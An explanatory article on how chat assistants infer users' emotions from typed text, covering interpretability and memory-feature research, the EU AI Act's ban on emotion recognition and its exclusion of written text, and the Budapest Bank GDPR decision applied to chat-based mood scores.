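# Emotion inference by chat assistants and the legal limits on emotion recognition

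## How a chat assistant infers feelings, and what the law calls emotion recognition

A computer system performs affect inference when it estimates a person's emotion, mood or distress. Researchers have built systems that do this since the 1990s, many of them using cameras, microphones and sensors worn on the body. Chat assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, infer affect from typed words. They are general-purpose conversational systems that run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People tell these assistants about their jobs, illnesses and break-ups, and the wording often shows how they feel.

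The AI Act, the European Union's general regulation on artificial intelligence, restricts inferring emotions from faces, voices and other biometric data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these restrictions as not covering written text. Under this interpretation, a call-centre program that detects anger in a customer's voice is subject to rules that do not apply to one that detects anger in a typed complaint.

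### Emotion, mood, sentiment and intention

An emotion is a temporary state such as anger or fear, and it is usually about something. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. In language processing, sentiment is the positive or negative slant of a text. It describes the text more than the writer, since a cheerful person can write a scathing restaurant review. An intention is a commitment to do something. Distress is suffering bad enough that the person may need help, whatever emotions are involved.

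Software that labels emotions mostly chooses from a short list, most commonly anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) object that such lists count frustration as anger and leave out what the emotion is directed at. Both problems arise with a message like "I can't cope with this any more". None of the six labels fits being overwhelmed very well, and they omit the crucial detail of whether "this" is a marriage or a spreadsheet.

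The AI Act's vocabulary is looser. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give an open-ended list of emotions that includes shame, contempt and amusement, and they exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act neither separates mood from emotion nor defines intention. The failure to separate mood from emotion is probably less serious than it looks, since the European Commission gives a smartwatch that monitors mood as an example of emotion recognition. The lack of a definition of intention causes more difficulty, because a system that looks for suicidal intent in a distressed person is predicting an act as well as estimating a feeling.

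### What can happen to one message

If a user types "I can't cope with this any more" to a chat assistant, the least visible result is a gentler reply. Nobody has to program this. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model predicts people's words better if it represents their feelings, because a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. Later training shapes the model into a helpful assistant, which can draw on the same ability when it answers users. This is implicit inference, meaning affect inference that only shapes the assistant's reply and leaves no separate record.

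Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for it inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then fed the stories back in and recorded the activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. For each emotion *e* they calculated

*v*(*e*) = (average activation over stories about *e*) − (average activation over all the emotions)

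and removed components that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations on a new text point along it, the more active the concept of that emotion is at that moment. When a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, the reading for "afraid" rose with the dose, although only a number in the sentence had changed.

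Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the same work for general readers, has an example close to the message above. A user writes "Everything is just terrible right now", and the "loving" direction becomes active before and during the reply. That reading reflects the tone of the coming answer rather than an estimate of how the user feels. To distinguish the two, the researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's feeling differs from the tone of a fitting reply. In one, the user breezily dismisses weeks of chest pain. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings at the marker that opens the assistant's turn (r = 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match). Readings at the marker predicted the tone of the reply better (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The model apparently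 computes the user's feeling and the tone of its reply separately.

The significance of this result is disputed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the story experiment with new stories, replacing the language model's activations with averaged word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words each word tends to appear near. The averages sorted stories among twelve emotions far better than chance, even though the story writer had instructions never to name the emotion. Being able to decode an emotion from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has a *concept* of it. The replication does not address a separate finding of Sofroniew and colleagues, that artificially strengthening these directions changes the model's behaviour. The result is hardly reassuring for privacy, because if crude word statistics can estimate a writer's feelings fairly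 well, then estimating them is easy.

The tone of a reply is also a poor guide to what the model has detected. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained small classifiers (probes) to read the user's emotion from the activations of several freely available models. In two of those models, the probes could still read the emotion in the user's message hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) into the reply. Anger and fear lasted longest, and joy faded quickly. Yet one of the two models expressed anger in only about 18% of its replies to angry messages. However, the emotion labels came from another language model, so the probes recovered that model's labels rather than the writers' own accounts of what they felt.

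Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting internal record of a speaker's emotional state and found no convincing evidence of one. They suspect that the model looks back at the earlier text when it needs to. If so, the model keeps no separate record of the user's feelings. Its estimate would last only as long as the conversation stays in its context, and only the transcript would remain afterwards.

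The company that runs the assistant might also pass every message through a second program that only estimates distress. For "I can't cope with this any more", the program might return, say, 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the message is flagged because the company has set the threshold at 0.8. This is explicit inference, meaning affect inference that produces a label, score or flag which someone can store or act on. As Ifländer and colleagues observe, such a result may inform a human decision or trigger an automatic response. For example, a reviewer might open the chat, or a crisis line number might appear on the screen. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would flag more people in trouble, but also more people who are only frustrated with a task.

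A company does not strictly need the second program. Zhang and Zhong also asked their models directly for a label, and the models returned the emotion in a small data record that other software could use. Their probes can also extract a label from a model that has not been asked for one. Whether an inference is implicit or explicit therefore depends on what the operator chooses to record, and very little on what the model can infer.

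Several chat assistants also have a memory feature, which saves notes about the user from their messages for later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their own data under EU data-protection law and donated it. Only 4% of the notes followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest unasked. About half of all the notes (52%) held psychological information, mostly wishes and goals, and 14% of those, or about one in fourteen of all notes, recorded emotions. One of these reads "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

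Most of the notes stayed close to what people had typed. Dash and colleagues used a language model to check the notes against each user's history, and it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased there, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because users had uploaded files that the model did not see. ChatGPT's inferences could be very small, as when it turned a request for bands like Nirvana into a note that the user likes Nirvana. A similar inference from "I can't cope with this any more" to "User struggles to cope" would turn one bad evening into a lasting description of a person. If the operator then passes the note to an employer, an advertiser or a relative, the user can no longer correct it by typing another sentence.

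### Biometric data and the legal term

The words a user types are text, but the rhythm of the keystrokes can be biometric data. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial images and fingerprints are the usual examples, but voice, gait and heart rate also count. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a narrower definition, which also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

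The Act defines an *emotion recognition system* as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It bans using AI to infer emotions from such data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety purposes, and classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the ban does not cover written text, although keystrokes count as biometric data.

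The definition turns on the step from a visible sign to a feeling. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act Spotlight on Emotional Recognition Systems in the Workplace* (2025) illustrates this with a job interview: software that reports that the candidate is smiling stays outside the ban, and software that concludes that the candidate is happy comes under it. Once a system takes that step from biometric data, the definition reaches a long way. According to the European Commission, a call-centre program that infers anger from pitch and volume qualifies even if it identifies nobody, and the mood-monitoring smartwatch qualifies even if only the wearer sees the result. Compare the note about the lonely ChatGPT user. An operator could keep it for years and sell it, and the assistant would still not be an emotion recognition system, because the input was text. (Other laws may well apply.)

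In technical usage, emotion recognition also includes inference from text. The American privacy group EPIC, in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, lists text alongside images, audio and bodily signals as material for emotion recognition, and Ifländer and colleagues also include language among the inputs. The wider term "affect inference" avoids confusion with the narrower legal meaning.

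### Harm from error and harm from success

Harm from error happens when an inference is wrong and someone relies on it. For example, an insurance clerk who writes plays in the evenings might type "I can't cope with this any more" into the office chat assistant as a line of dialogue. If the system flags distress and a manager sees the flag, the manager might promote somebody else because of it. Harm from error also includes missed cases, such as when a system scores a desperate message as ordinary grumbling and no help comes.

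An inference can also harm someone when it is right, or at least useful enough for someone else to exploit. For example, a companion chatbot, which people use for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, might correctly detect at two in the morning that a user is lonely, and the operator might pick that moment to offer a more expensive subscription. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) calls this route to harm the success pathway and distinguishes it from the error pathway, where the harm comes from a wrong inference.

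As emotion inference becomes more accurate, an objection that rests only on its unreliability weakens, because fewer clerks lose promotions over a misread line of dialogue. But the case against using it to time a sales offer to a lonely user at two in the morning gets stronger, because lonely users become easier to find. Accurate inference is not harmful in itself. A system could use the same score to show the user a crisis line number.

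The official reasons for the EU restrictions mainly concern error. The European Commission's text of *Recital 44* begins with doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations and the systems have limited reliability. But the recital also calls the systems intrusive and refers to the imbalance of power at work and in education, concerns that would apply even if the systems were perfectly accurate.

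Do these reasons also apply to written text? Words might be a better guide to feelings than faces are, which would weaken the argument from error but not the argument from power. The other question is whether inferring feelings enables manipulation, meaning influence that works by impairing or bypassing a person's reflective choice. Inferring that a user is lonely might give a system power over that user, or the system might be just as persuasive without the inference.

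## The EU ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools

The AI Act deals with emotion recognition in three places. Article 5 bans it at work and in schools. Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, classes it as high-risk everywhere else, so companies may sell and use it if they meet safety duties. Article 50 requires anyone who uses a permitted system to tell the people exposed to it. Annex III and Article 50 both use the Act's defined term, "emotion recognition system", which requires biometric data, so they fairly clearly do not cover typed words. The ban does not use that term, so the Commission has had to interpret the ban as limited to biometric data, and a court could disagree.

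### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to place on the market, put into service for this specific purpose, or use "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education. Systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt. Because the article lists selling and using separately, both a software company that sells such a system to employers and an employer that uses one can breach it.

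The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) define "workplace" broadly to include cars, building sites and virtual spaces. The ban protects volunteers, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger. Video-call software may not report a team's emotional tone from voices and faces, even to prevent conflict.

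The ban covers education just as broadly, including admissions. The European Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that infers emotions. The ban doesn't apply to someone who downloads the app at home, but a school may not require its students to use it. During an online exam, a university may track a student's eye movements to catch cheating, but not to detect anxiety.

The Commission also permits a call centre to analyse its employees' emotions for their personal training, as long as the personnel department never sees the results and they have no effect on promotion or assessment. The Act has no exception for training. The Commission seems to reason that the employer's power over the employee does less damage if a score has no consequences. An employee might reasonably doubt that a score on the company's own server will never have any effect.

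It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. The definition of an emotion recognition system includes both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban doesn't cover intentions, and that an employer might therefore be free to predict from an employee's face in meetings that she is about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both interpret the ban as covering intentions.

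### The reasons in Recital 44

Recital 44 gives discrimination as a reason for the ban, alongside the weak science, the intrusion and the imbalance of power.

The European Commission's text of the recital lists the scientific shortcomings and then continues with "Therefore", as if both discrimination and intrusion followed from unreliability. Unreliability can lead to discrimination, because a system that reads the facial expressions of one culture worse than those of another will produce more false reports of anger about the people it reads badly. But intrusion, which the Commission connects to privacy, human dignity and freedom of thought in its Guidelines, does not depend on error.

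The recital describes the harm as unfavourable treatment, as when a manager learns that an employee is angry and holds it against her. It does not give manipulation as a reason for the ban, as when an assistant detects her resentment and words a request for weekend work to influence her response. The Act bans harmful manipulation separately, and the Commission notes that this ban could apply to emotion recognition outside work and education.

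The scientific doubts cannot explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools, since faces are no easier to read in a shop than in an office. The legal scholar Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, calls the policy a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, under which doubt about a technology's safety is a reason to hold it back. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a body-worn police camera that infers from posture and gait that someone is angry and likely to fight is high-risk, so the Act permits it under conditions. A wrong inference by the police could easily do more harm than one by a personnel department.

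According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's data protection bodies called inferring emotions with AI "highly undesirable" and asked for a general ban, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. The legislators limited the ban to work and education, and the Forum thinks the main reason was the imbalance of power in those settings. That reason makes the exclusion of text harder to justify, since an employer has the same power over an employee whether it analyses her voice or her emails.

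### The medical and safety exceptions

The European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. A therapeutic use must involve a medical device with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. Safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use this exception to prevent theft. An employer with a valid reason must still consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and may not reuse the data for any other purpose.

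For example, an employer may measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not then use the readings to judge that person's performance. Software may help an employee with autism to understand what colleagues are feeling. General monitoring of well-being and systems for detecting burnout or depression do not qualify. This is strict, because an employer who sincerely wants to catch burnout early may not analyse voices for it even if the system works well. The Commission notes, however, that wearing a monitoring device all day may itself add to stress, which is a reason for caution about routine monitoring.

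On the Commission's reading, none of this applies to text, so the same employer could search employees' emails for signs of burnout without needing an exception to Article 5(1)(f). Data protection law still applies and is a serious obstacle. The omission of text also makes protective uses easier. A company assistant can show a crisis line to an employee who types that he wants to die, without anyone first certifying it as a medical device. If the assistant relied on his tone of voice, the company would have to argue that it was protecting life, under an exception that does not cover detecting depression.

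### How written text drops out

Annex III, point 1(c), and Article 50(3) both refer to emotion recognition systems, so the definition in Article 3(39), which requires biometric data, applies to them. Article 5(1)(f) refers instead to AI systems that infer emotions. Read on its own, it would cover a program that infers an employee's mood from her emails.

The European Commission removes that possibility in paragraph 245 of the Guidelines. It argues that the ban should have a similar scope to the other rules on emotion recognition "for consistency reasons", and so cover only inferences from biometric data. Paragraph 251 gives examples in which keystrokes fall inside the ban and written text falls outside it. Paragraph 265 contains a general exclusion for inferring emotions and sentiments without biometric data.

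The text example in paragraph 251 is a system that infers emotions "to define the style or the tone of a certain article". A newspaper might use such a system to check whether an editorial sounds too gloomy. The result would describe the editorial, but would not reliably show how the journalist feels. An assistant that reads an employee's messages and reports that she is unhappy, however, is judging a person. The general exclusion in paragraph 265 is not limited to judgements about documents, so it is difficult to argue that the Commission excluded only those, as one could if paragraph 251 stood alone.

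The European Commission repeated this example in its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems and added stylometry, the statistical study of an author's habits of wording. Stylometry can help identify a writer, roughly as gait can help identify someone on camera. It is therefore the kind of text analysis most like behavioural biometrics, and a lawyer might well argue that a writing style is a "behavioural characteristic" under Article 3(34). The Commission evidently disagrees, at least when stylometry is used to define the tone of an article.

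### Arguments for and against the Commission's reading

The argument from consistency is stronger than it may look. Suppose the ban did cover text. A program that detects anger in customers' typed complaints would still fall under none of the three rules, because it uses no biometric data. But if the company used the same program on its employees, it would risk the Act's highest penalty. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series on the bans, gives that penalty as 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Switching from customers to employees moves voice analysis from high-risk to banned, but it would move text analysis from no rule on emotion recognition at all to a ban. Legislators could choose that, but one would expect some sign that they had.

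The Commission's position also has some support in the recital, since the recital's sentence about discrimination and intrusion concerns systems that use biometric data. *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024), which the American privacy group EPIC wrote two months before the Guidelines came out, already described the ban as one on inferring emotions from biometric data.

A ban that included text would be hard to apply to chat assistants. If implicit inference counted as inferring emotions at work, an assistant that answered a stressed employee more gently might be unlawful, and so might almost every other chat assistant used in an office. A court could avoid this by requiring an explicit inference, such as a label or score, but the Act does not draw that distinction.

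The best reason for treating text differently from bodily signals is probably that people have more control over what they write. They can leave their feelings out of an email much more easily than they can control a tremor in the voice or a racing heart. This difference shrinks as the amount of text grows. From a few hundred messages about spreadsheets, a model might infer a low mood that the writer never chose to reveal.

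The first argument against the Commission's position is the wording of the Act. The next item on the same list, Article 5(1)(g), bans certain systems that categorise people "based on their biometric data", so the drafters could have written the same limit into Article 5(1)(f), but they did not. They also defined a term that includes the limit and used it in Annex III and Article 50, but not in this ban. Lawyers usually assume that such differences in wording reflect a difference in meaning. The sentence in Recital 44 that calls for the ban also refers to detecting people's emotional state in situations related to work and education, without mentioning biometric data.

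The purpose of the ban supports the same conclusion. If the ban mainly aims to protect people from those who have power over them, it makes little sense to let an employer infer emotions from an employee's messages but not from her face. This is a loophole in the everyday sense of the word, because an employer who wants to know which employees are unhappy can switch from voice analysis to text analysis and get a similar list of names.

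The critics have the better argument on the wording alone, but the structure of the Act favours the Commission. The Guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission states in them, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A national court hearing a dispute about an emotion-scoring system could refer the question to that Court.

The Court might also narrow the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under Recital 14, the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's narrower one, which requires unique identification. The Commission applies the Act's broader definition without discussing that recital. If the Court followed Recital 14 strictly, a system that detects anger in a voice but cannot identify the speaker might also fall outside the ban. An employer appealing a fine would have good reason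 to make this argument.

### Words, typing rhythm and voice

An insurance company might give its staff a chat assistant. If a manager makes a clerk redo a report for the third time and she answers "Fine, I'll do it again", the assistant might note for the manager that the clerk is unhappy.

On the Commission's reading, the ban does not apply if the assistant based this on her words. The assistant is not an emotion recognition system either, so Article 50(3) does not oblige the company to tell her about it. It might still be high-risk, because Annex III has a separate entry for systems that manage working relationships, which does not depend on biometric data. The assistant could come under that entry if the company intends the unhappiness score to influence promotions.

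If the assistant instead relies on her typing rhythm, such as longer pauses between keys, the company breaches the ban. The conclusion about her is the same, and the evidence may well be worse, since she might have paused for some other reason. The ban also applies if she dictates her answer and the assistant judges her from pitch and volume. If the software transcribes her speech and analyses only the transcript, the inference again rests on words and presumably falls outside the ban, although none of the Commission's examples of the ban deals with a transcript.

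If the person who writes "Fine, I'll do it again" is instead a customer whose claim form the company has rejected for the third time, the ban does not apply, whatever input the assistant uses. If the assistant infers the customer's emotions from words alone, none of the Act's three rules on emotion recognition applies. If it uses typing rhythm or voice, it is a high-risk system, and the company must tell the customer about it.

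| What the assistant analyses | The employee | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| Typed words | Outside the ban on the Commission's reading; possibly high-risk as a tool for managing workers | Outside all three rules on emotion recognition |
| Typing rhythm | Banned since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons | Permitted, with a duty to inform since 2 August 2026 and high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
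| Voice | Banned since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons | Permitted, with a duty to inform since 2 August 2026 and high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the company must tell people clearly that an emotion recognition system is operating, at the latest when they first encounter it. This duty also applies when the people are children and when a company analyses recordings afterwards. One of the Commission's examples is a message that pops up before a computer game starts and tells players that the system records their faces to capture their emotions. The Act does not require the company to explain why it wants this information, although data protection law does. The duty does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing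 or investigating crime.

High-risk status would give the customer more protection. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, must assess the risks and ensure that the system performs accurately, and a person must be able to oversee it. A provider can sometimes avoid this status by showing that its system only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. According to the European Commission, profiling includes any assessment or prediction of someone's personal characteristics, so a system that scores a customer's anger probably profiles that customer.

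These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the amendment leaves the existing bans in force and does not change the general August 2026 date for the transparency duties. The customer therefore has a right to know that a system is analysing her voice, but until December 2027 the Act does not require anyone to ensure that the analysis is accurate, even though Recital 44 lists unreliability first among the problems with such systems.

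Phone calls complicate the example because the insurer may analyse the customer's voice for anger but not the clerk's, and both are on the line. The European Commission accepts that some systems, such as those used to detect aggression at a football stadium, will unavoidably pick up employees too. It keeps such systems outside the ban if their main aim is not to assess employees, and makes the company that uses them responsible for safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this treatment of the problem superficial. A call centre could at least separate the two audio channels and discard the clerk's before the analysis.

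### Voice modes and the purpose of a general assistant

Many chat assistants can now hold a spoken conversation. Some voice modes give the language model only a transcript, which omits most of the speaker's tone. In others, the model processes the sound directly, so pitch, hesitation and sighs can influence the reply. Only these direct-audio modes give the model much biometric data for inferring a user's feelings.

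The European Commission does not count detecting a smile, a raised voice or a whisper as emotion recognition by itself. An assistant can therefore lower its volume in response to a whisper without falling under the definition, but it may fall under it if it concludes from the whisper that the user is frightened. When the inference is implicit, an outside observer may be unable to tell which of these happened, because both can produce the same quiet, gentle reply.

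The European Commission addresses companion chatbots in one paragraph of its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. It writes that the Act does not specifically class language-based companions as high-risk, but that some might qualify if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video calls. (The paragraph refers to point 1(b) of Annex III, which covers sorting people into categories, evidently by mistake for point 1(c).) These rules therefore do not protect users who only type to a companion, though they may protect those who call it.

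Article 3(39) covers systems "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions or intentions, and the European Commission's draft equates a system's intended use with the purpose its provider defines. A general-purpose assistant offered for writing, coding and research does not become an emotion recognition system just because it can tell that a user is sad. The provider's advertising can change that, because under the Act a system's intended purpose depends partly on its promotional material. A company that advertises a voice mode as sensing the user's mood would find it hard to deny that sensing mood is one of the system's purposes.

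The ban's application is less certain in cases between these. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers secondary functions, such as emotion inference in a program for transcribing meetings. The European Commission adds to the uncertainty in a footnote to its Guidelines on the ban, where it suggests that the ban may apply to placing a system on the market if the technology is merely capable of inferring emotions. Taken literally, this could make it unlawful to sell almost any advanced voice assistant to employers. The Commission is very unlikely to have meant that, and its later draft on high-risk systems focuses instead on the provider's stated purpose.

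The provider's purpose matters less for employers, because the ban also covers use. Suppose a manager uploads a recording of a staff meeting to a general-purpose assistant and asks who sounded resentful. If the assistant answers from the voices, the company has used an AI system to infer emotions at work, whatever the provider intended. Under the Commission's reading, the ban does not cover the same question asked about pasted written minutes.

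The provider's terms may forbid both requests. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited inferring a person's emotions in workplace and educational settings, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. The wording resembles Article 5(1)(f) and, like it, does not mention biometric data. The manager who pastes in the minutes could therefore break OpenAI's rules while complying with the Commission's interpretation of the law. If OpenAI noticed, the likely penalty would be a closed account. Such a clause also protects the provider by helping to show that inferring employees' emotions is not one of the product's purposes.

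The draft guidelines on high-risk systems may still change. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the European Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The Commission's finished guidelines on the duty to inform refer readers to the high-risk guidelines for the meaning of "emotion recognition system", so a company has to consult a draft to find out whether it must notify its customers.

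### Enforcement

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act's rules on penalties since 2 August 2025. National authorities are responsible for enforcing the ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes the resulting system as highly fragmented. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, the Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under any of them.

The reason for this silence is unclear. Some companies may have switched their systems off, and others may never have had one. Emotion recognition at work is also hard to detect from outside, because an employee who never sees her score has nothing to base a complaint on. The nearest precedent predates the Act and rests on the GDPR. In 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in its recorded phone calls.

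## EU rules that already cover written text: the Budapest Bank decision and the Platform Work Directive

Two other EU laws restrict emotion inference from any kind of input. The GDPR covers almost any automated use of information about an identifiable person, including a mood score that a company derives from typed words. The Platform Work Directive forbids platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo from processing data about the emotional state of people who find work through them.

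### The Budapest Bank decision

Budapest Bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, a program searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed how each client had felt. According to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary by the Hungarian data protection authority on the European Data Protection Board's website, the program ranked clients by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees marked some of them for customer service to call back and try to find out what had gone wrong. The program kept its results with the recordings for 45 days.

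According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2022), the program used silences, people talking over each other, keywords, and the speed, volume and tone of speech. A program can also search a chat transcript for keywords, so the ranking was based partly on evidence that does not depend on the sound of a voice.

The bank also analysed its employees' voices to measure their performance, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, by the law firm CMS, mentions rating the quality of work among the bank's purposes. The authority's summary refers only to the clients' emotions, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes the analysis of the employees as emotion recognition too. The GDPR covered the analysis of both groups, whereas the AI Act now bans scoring employees' emotions from their voices but permits scoring customers'.

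The authority, known by its Hungarian initials NAIH, learned of the program during a different case, opened an investigation in 2021 and issued its decision on 8 February 2022. The bank argued that the program stored no identifiable personal data. NAIH rejected this because each call had a unique number that could be traced to the client. The bank had also told its clients nothing about the analysis. According to Lewis Silkin, the bank said an explanation would have made the introduction to each call too long. Clients also had no technical means of objecting. NAIH classed the attempt to keep dissatisfied clients as marketing, which people have an unconditional right to refuse under the GDPR.

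The bank's legal justification was its "legitimate interests". The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest that is not outweighed by the interests and rights of the people concerned. As CMS explains, the bank had conflated two interests, keeping customers and working more efficiently, and had never properly examined whether the analysis was proportionate. Its own impact assessment concluded that the risk was high, but the bank had not put the safeguards in it into practice. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* adds that the full decision criticised the program for predicting clients' emotions poorly, which further weakened the bank's case because poor predictions make the intrusion harder to justify.

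NAIH wanted a separate weighing of interests for the employees. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that this was because they were in a vulnerable, subordinate position, and notes that similar reasoning underlies the AI Act's later ban.

NAIH fined the bank 250 million forints, or about €650,000. NAIH's *Report of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2023) calls the fine a record, and according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026), it was still the country's highest under the GDPR in May 2026. The authority ordered the bank to stop processing clients' emotional states and allowed the rest of the analysis to continue only if the bank made it lawful. The bank also had to inform its employees and limit the use of their data to what was necessary. A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*.

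Law firms differ slightly on how much the decision forbids. DLA Piper reads it as allowing emotion analysis only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as the treatment of some patients. CMS thinks NAIH hinted that only freely given, informed consent would justify it, but notes that NAIH did not find the AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself. Under either reading, a company needs real consent or an unusually good reason, and Budapest Bank had neither.

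NAIH's reasoning does not depend on biometrics. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that NAIH treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. The bank's breaches did not include Article 9, which gives extra protection to sensitive data. Voice data fall under Article 9 as biometric data only when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely, which is not necessary for detecting anger. The decision does not bind authorities in other countries, but they apply the same regulation.

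### A mood score from a chat transcript

Suppose the bank replaces its phone line with a chat window. A customer who has fallen behind on a loan types "I can't cope with this any more", and the nightly program gives her transcript a distress score of 0.91.

The score is personal data because the customer has logged in and the bank can link it to her, even though she never stated it herself. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, since opinions about a person count as well as facts. She can therefore demand a copy of her score. The GDPR would not apply if nobody could identify her. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) gives the example of a billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London that chose advertisements by the age, gender and mood of the people in front of it. A chat service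 with user accounts can seldom claim that its users are unidentifiable.

If the chat assistant only answers her more gently, she has no score to see or correct. The GDPR still applies to how her message is processed, but she would struggle to show that the assistant inferred anything.

The score also involves profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. NAIH found that Budapest Bank profiled its clients when it used their emotional state to predict their satisfaction. The finding would be the same if the program had analysed their words instead. Companies may profile people, but if they rely on legitimate interests, those people have a right to object.

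The bank next needs a legal basis. It can answer a question about a loan without scoring anyone's mood, so it can't easily claim that the score is necessary for its contract with the customer. That leaves consent or legitimate interests. A language model might well be more accurate than the voice program, which would address NAIH's complaint that the program worked badly. But greater accuracy would not address the complaint that clients knew nothing about the program, and it would make the intrusion worse.

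When the bank collects her messages, it must tell her about the scoring, its purpose and her right to object. Budapest Bank's excuse about long introductions would be even weaker here, since this bank could give the notice in a sentence above the text box.

Purpose limitation restricts what the bank can do with old transcripts, which it keeps to handle complaints and to prove what it told people. Searching them for unhappy customers is a further purpose, so without consent or a specific law it has to be compatible with the original one. Compatibility under the GDPR depends on the link between the purposes, the context in which the data was collected, the nature of the data, the consequences and the safeguards. Calling a customer to resolve a complaint is fairly close to the original purpose of handling complaints. Using the score to find customers desperate enough to accept a worse repayment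 plan is not, and the harm would clearly come from the score being accurate. NAIH found a breach of purpose limitation even though Budapest Bank's use was much milder than that.

The bank would almost certainly need an impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. Budapest Bank had one, but NAIH still found breaches of the articles that require appropriate measures and data protection by design, because the bank had not carried out what it had written down. For chat scores, real measures might include deleting the score after the callback, keeping it from the people who decide on credit, and letting customers turn the scoring off.

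Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Lewis Silkin, NAIH considered it enough that the program influenced the employees who chose whom to call, and it considered the effect on clients significant. The firm doubts both points. Its doubt about significance seems right, because an unexpected call from one's bank is a minor event. NAIH did not, however, list Article 22 among the breaches.

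The other doubt has weakened since then. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. A distress score could fall under the same rule if loan officers routinely refused anyone above 0.8, but it would not if they read the conversation and decided for themselves.

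### When a mood score becomes health data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, including health data, unless a specific exception applies. Emotions are not on its list. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that emotion data are never sensitive data in this legal sense, and that text sentiment analysis does not directly involve such data either. They make an exception for the input of systems that measure the body, because the GDPR treats information about a person's physiological state as health data. Heart-rate data therefore get stronger protection than an inference that someone is miserable, which is an odd result given that both authors recognise that emotions are intimate.

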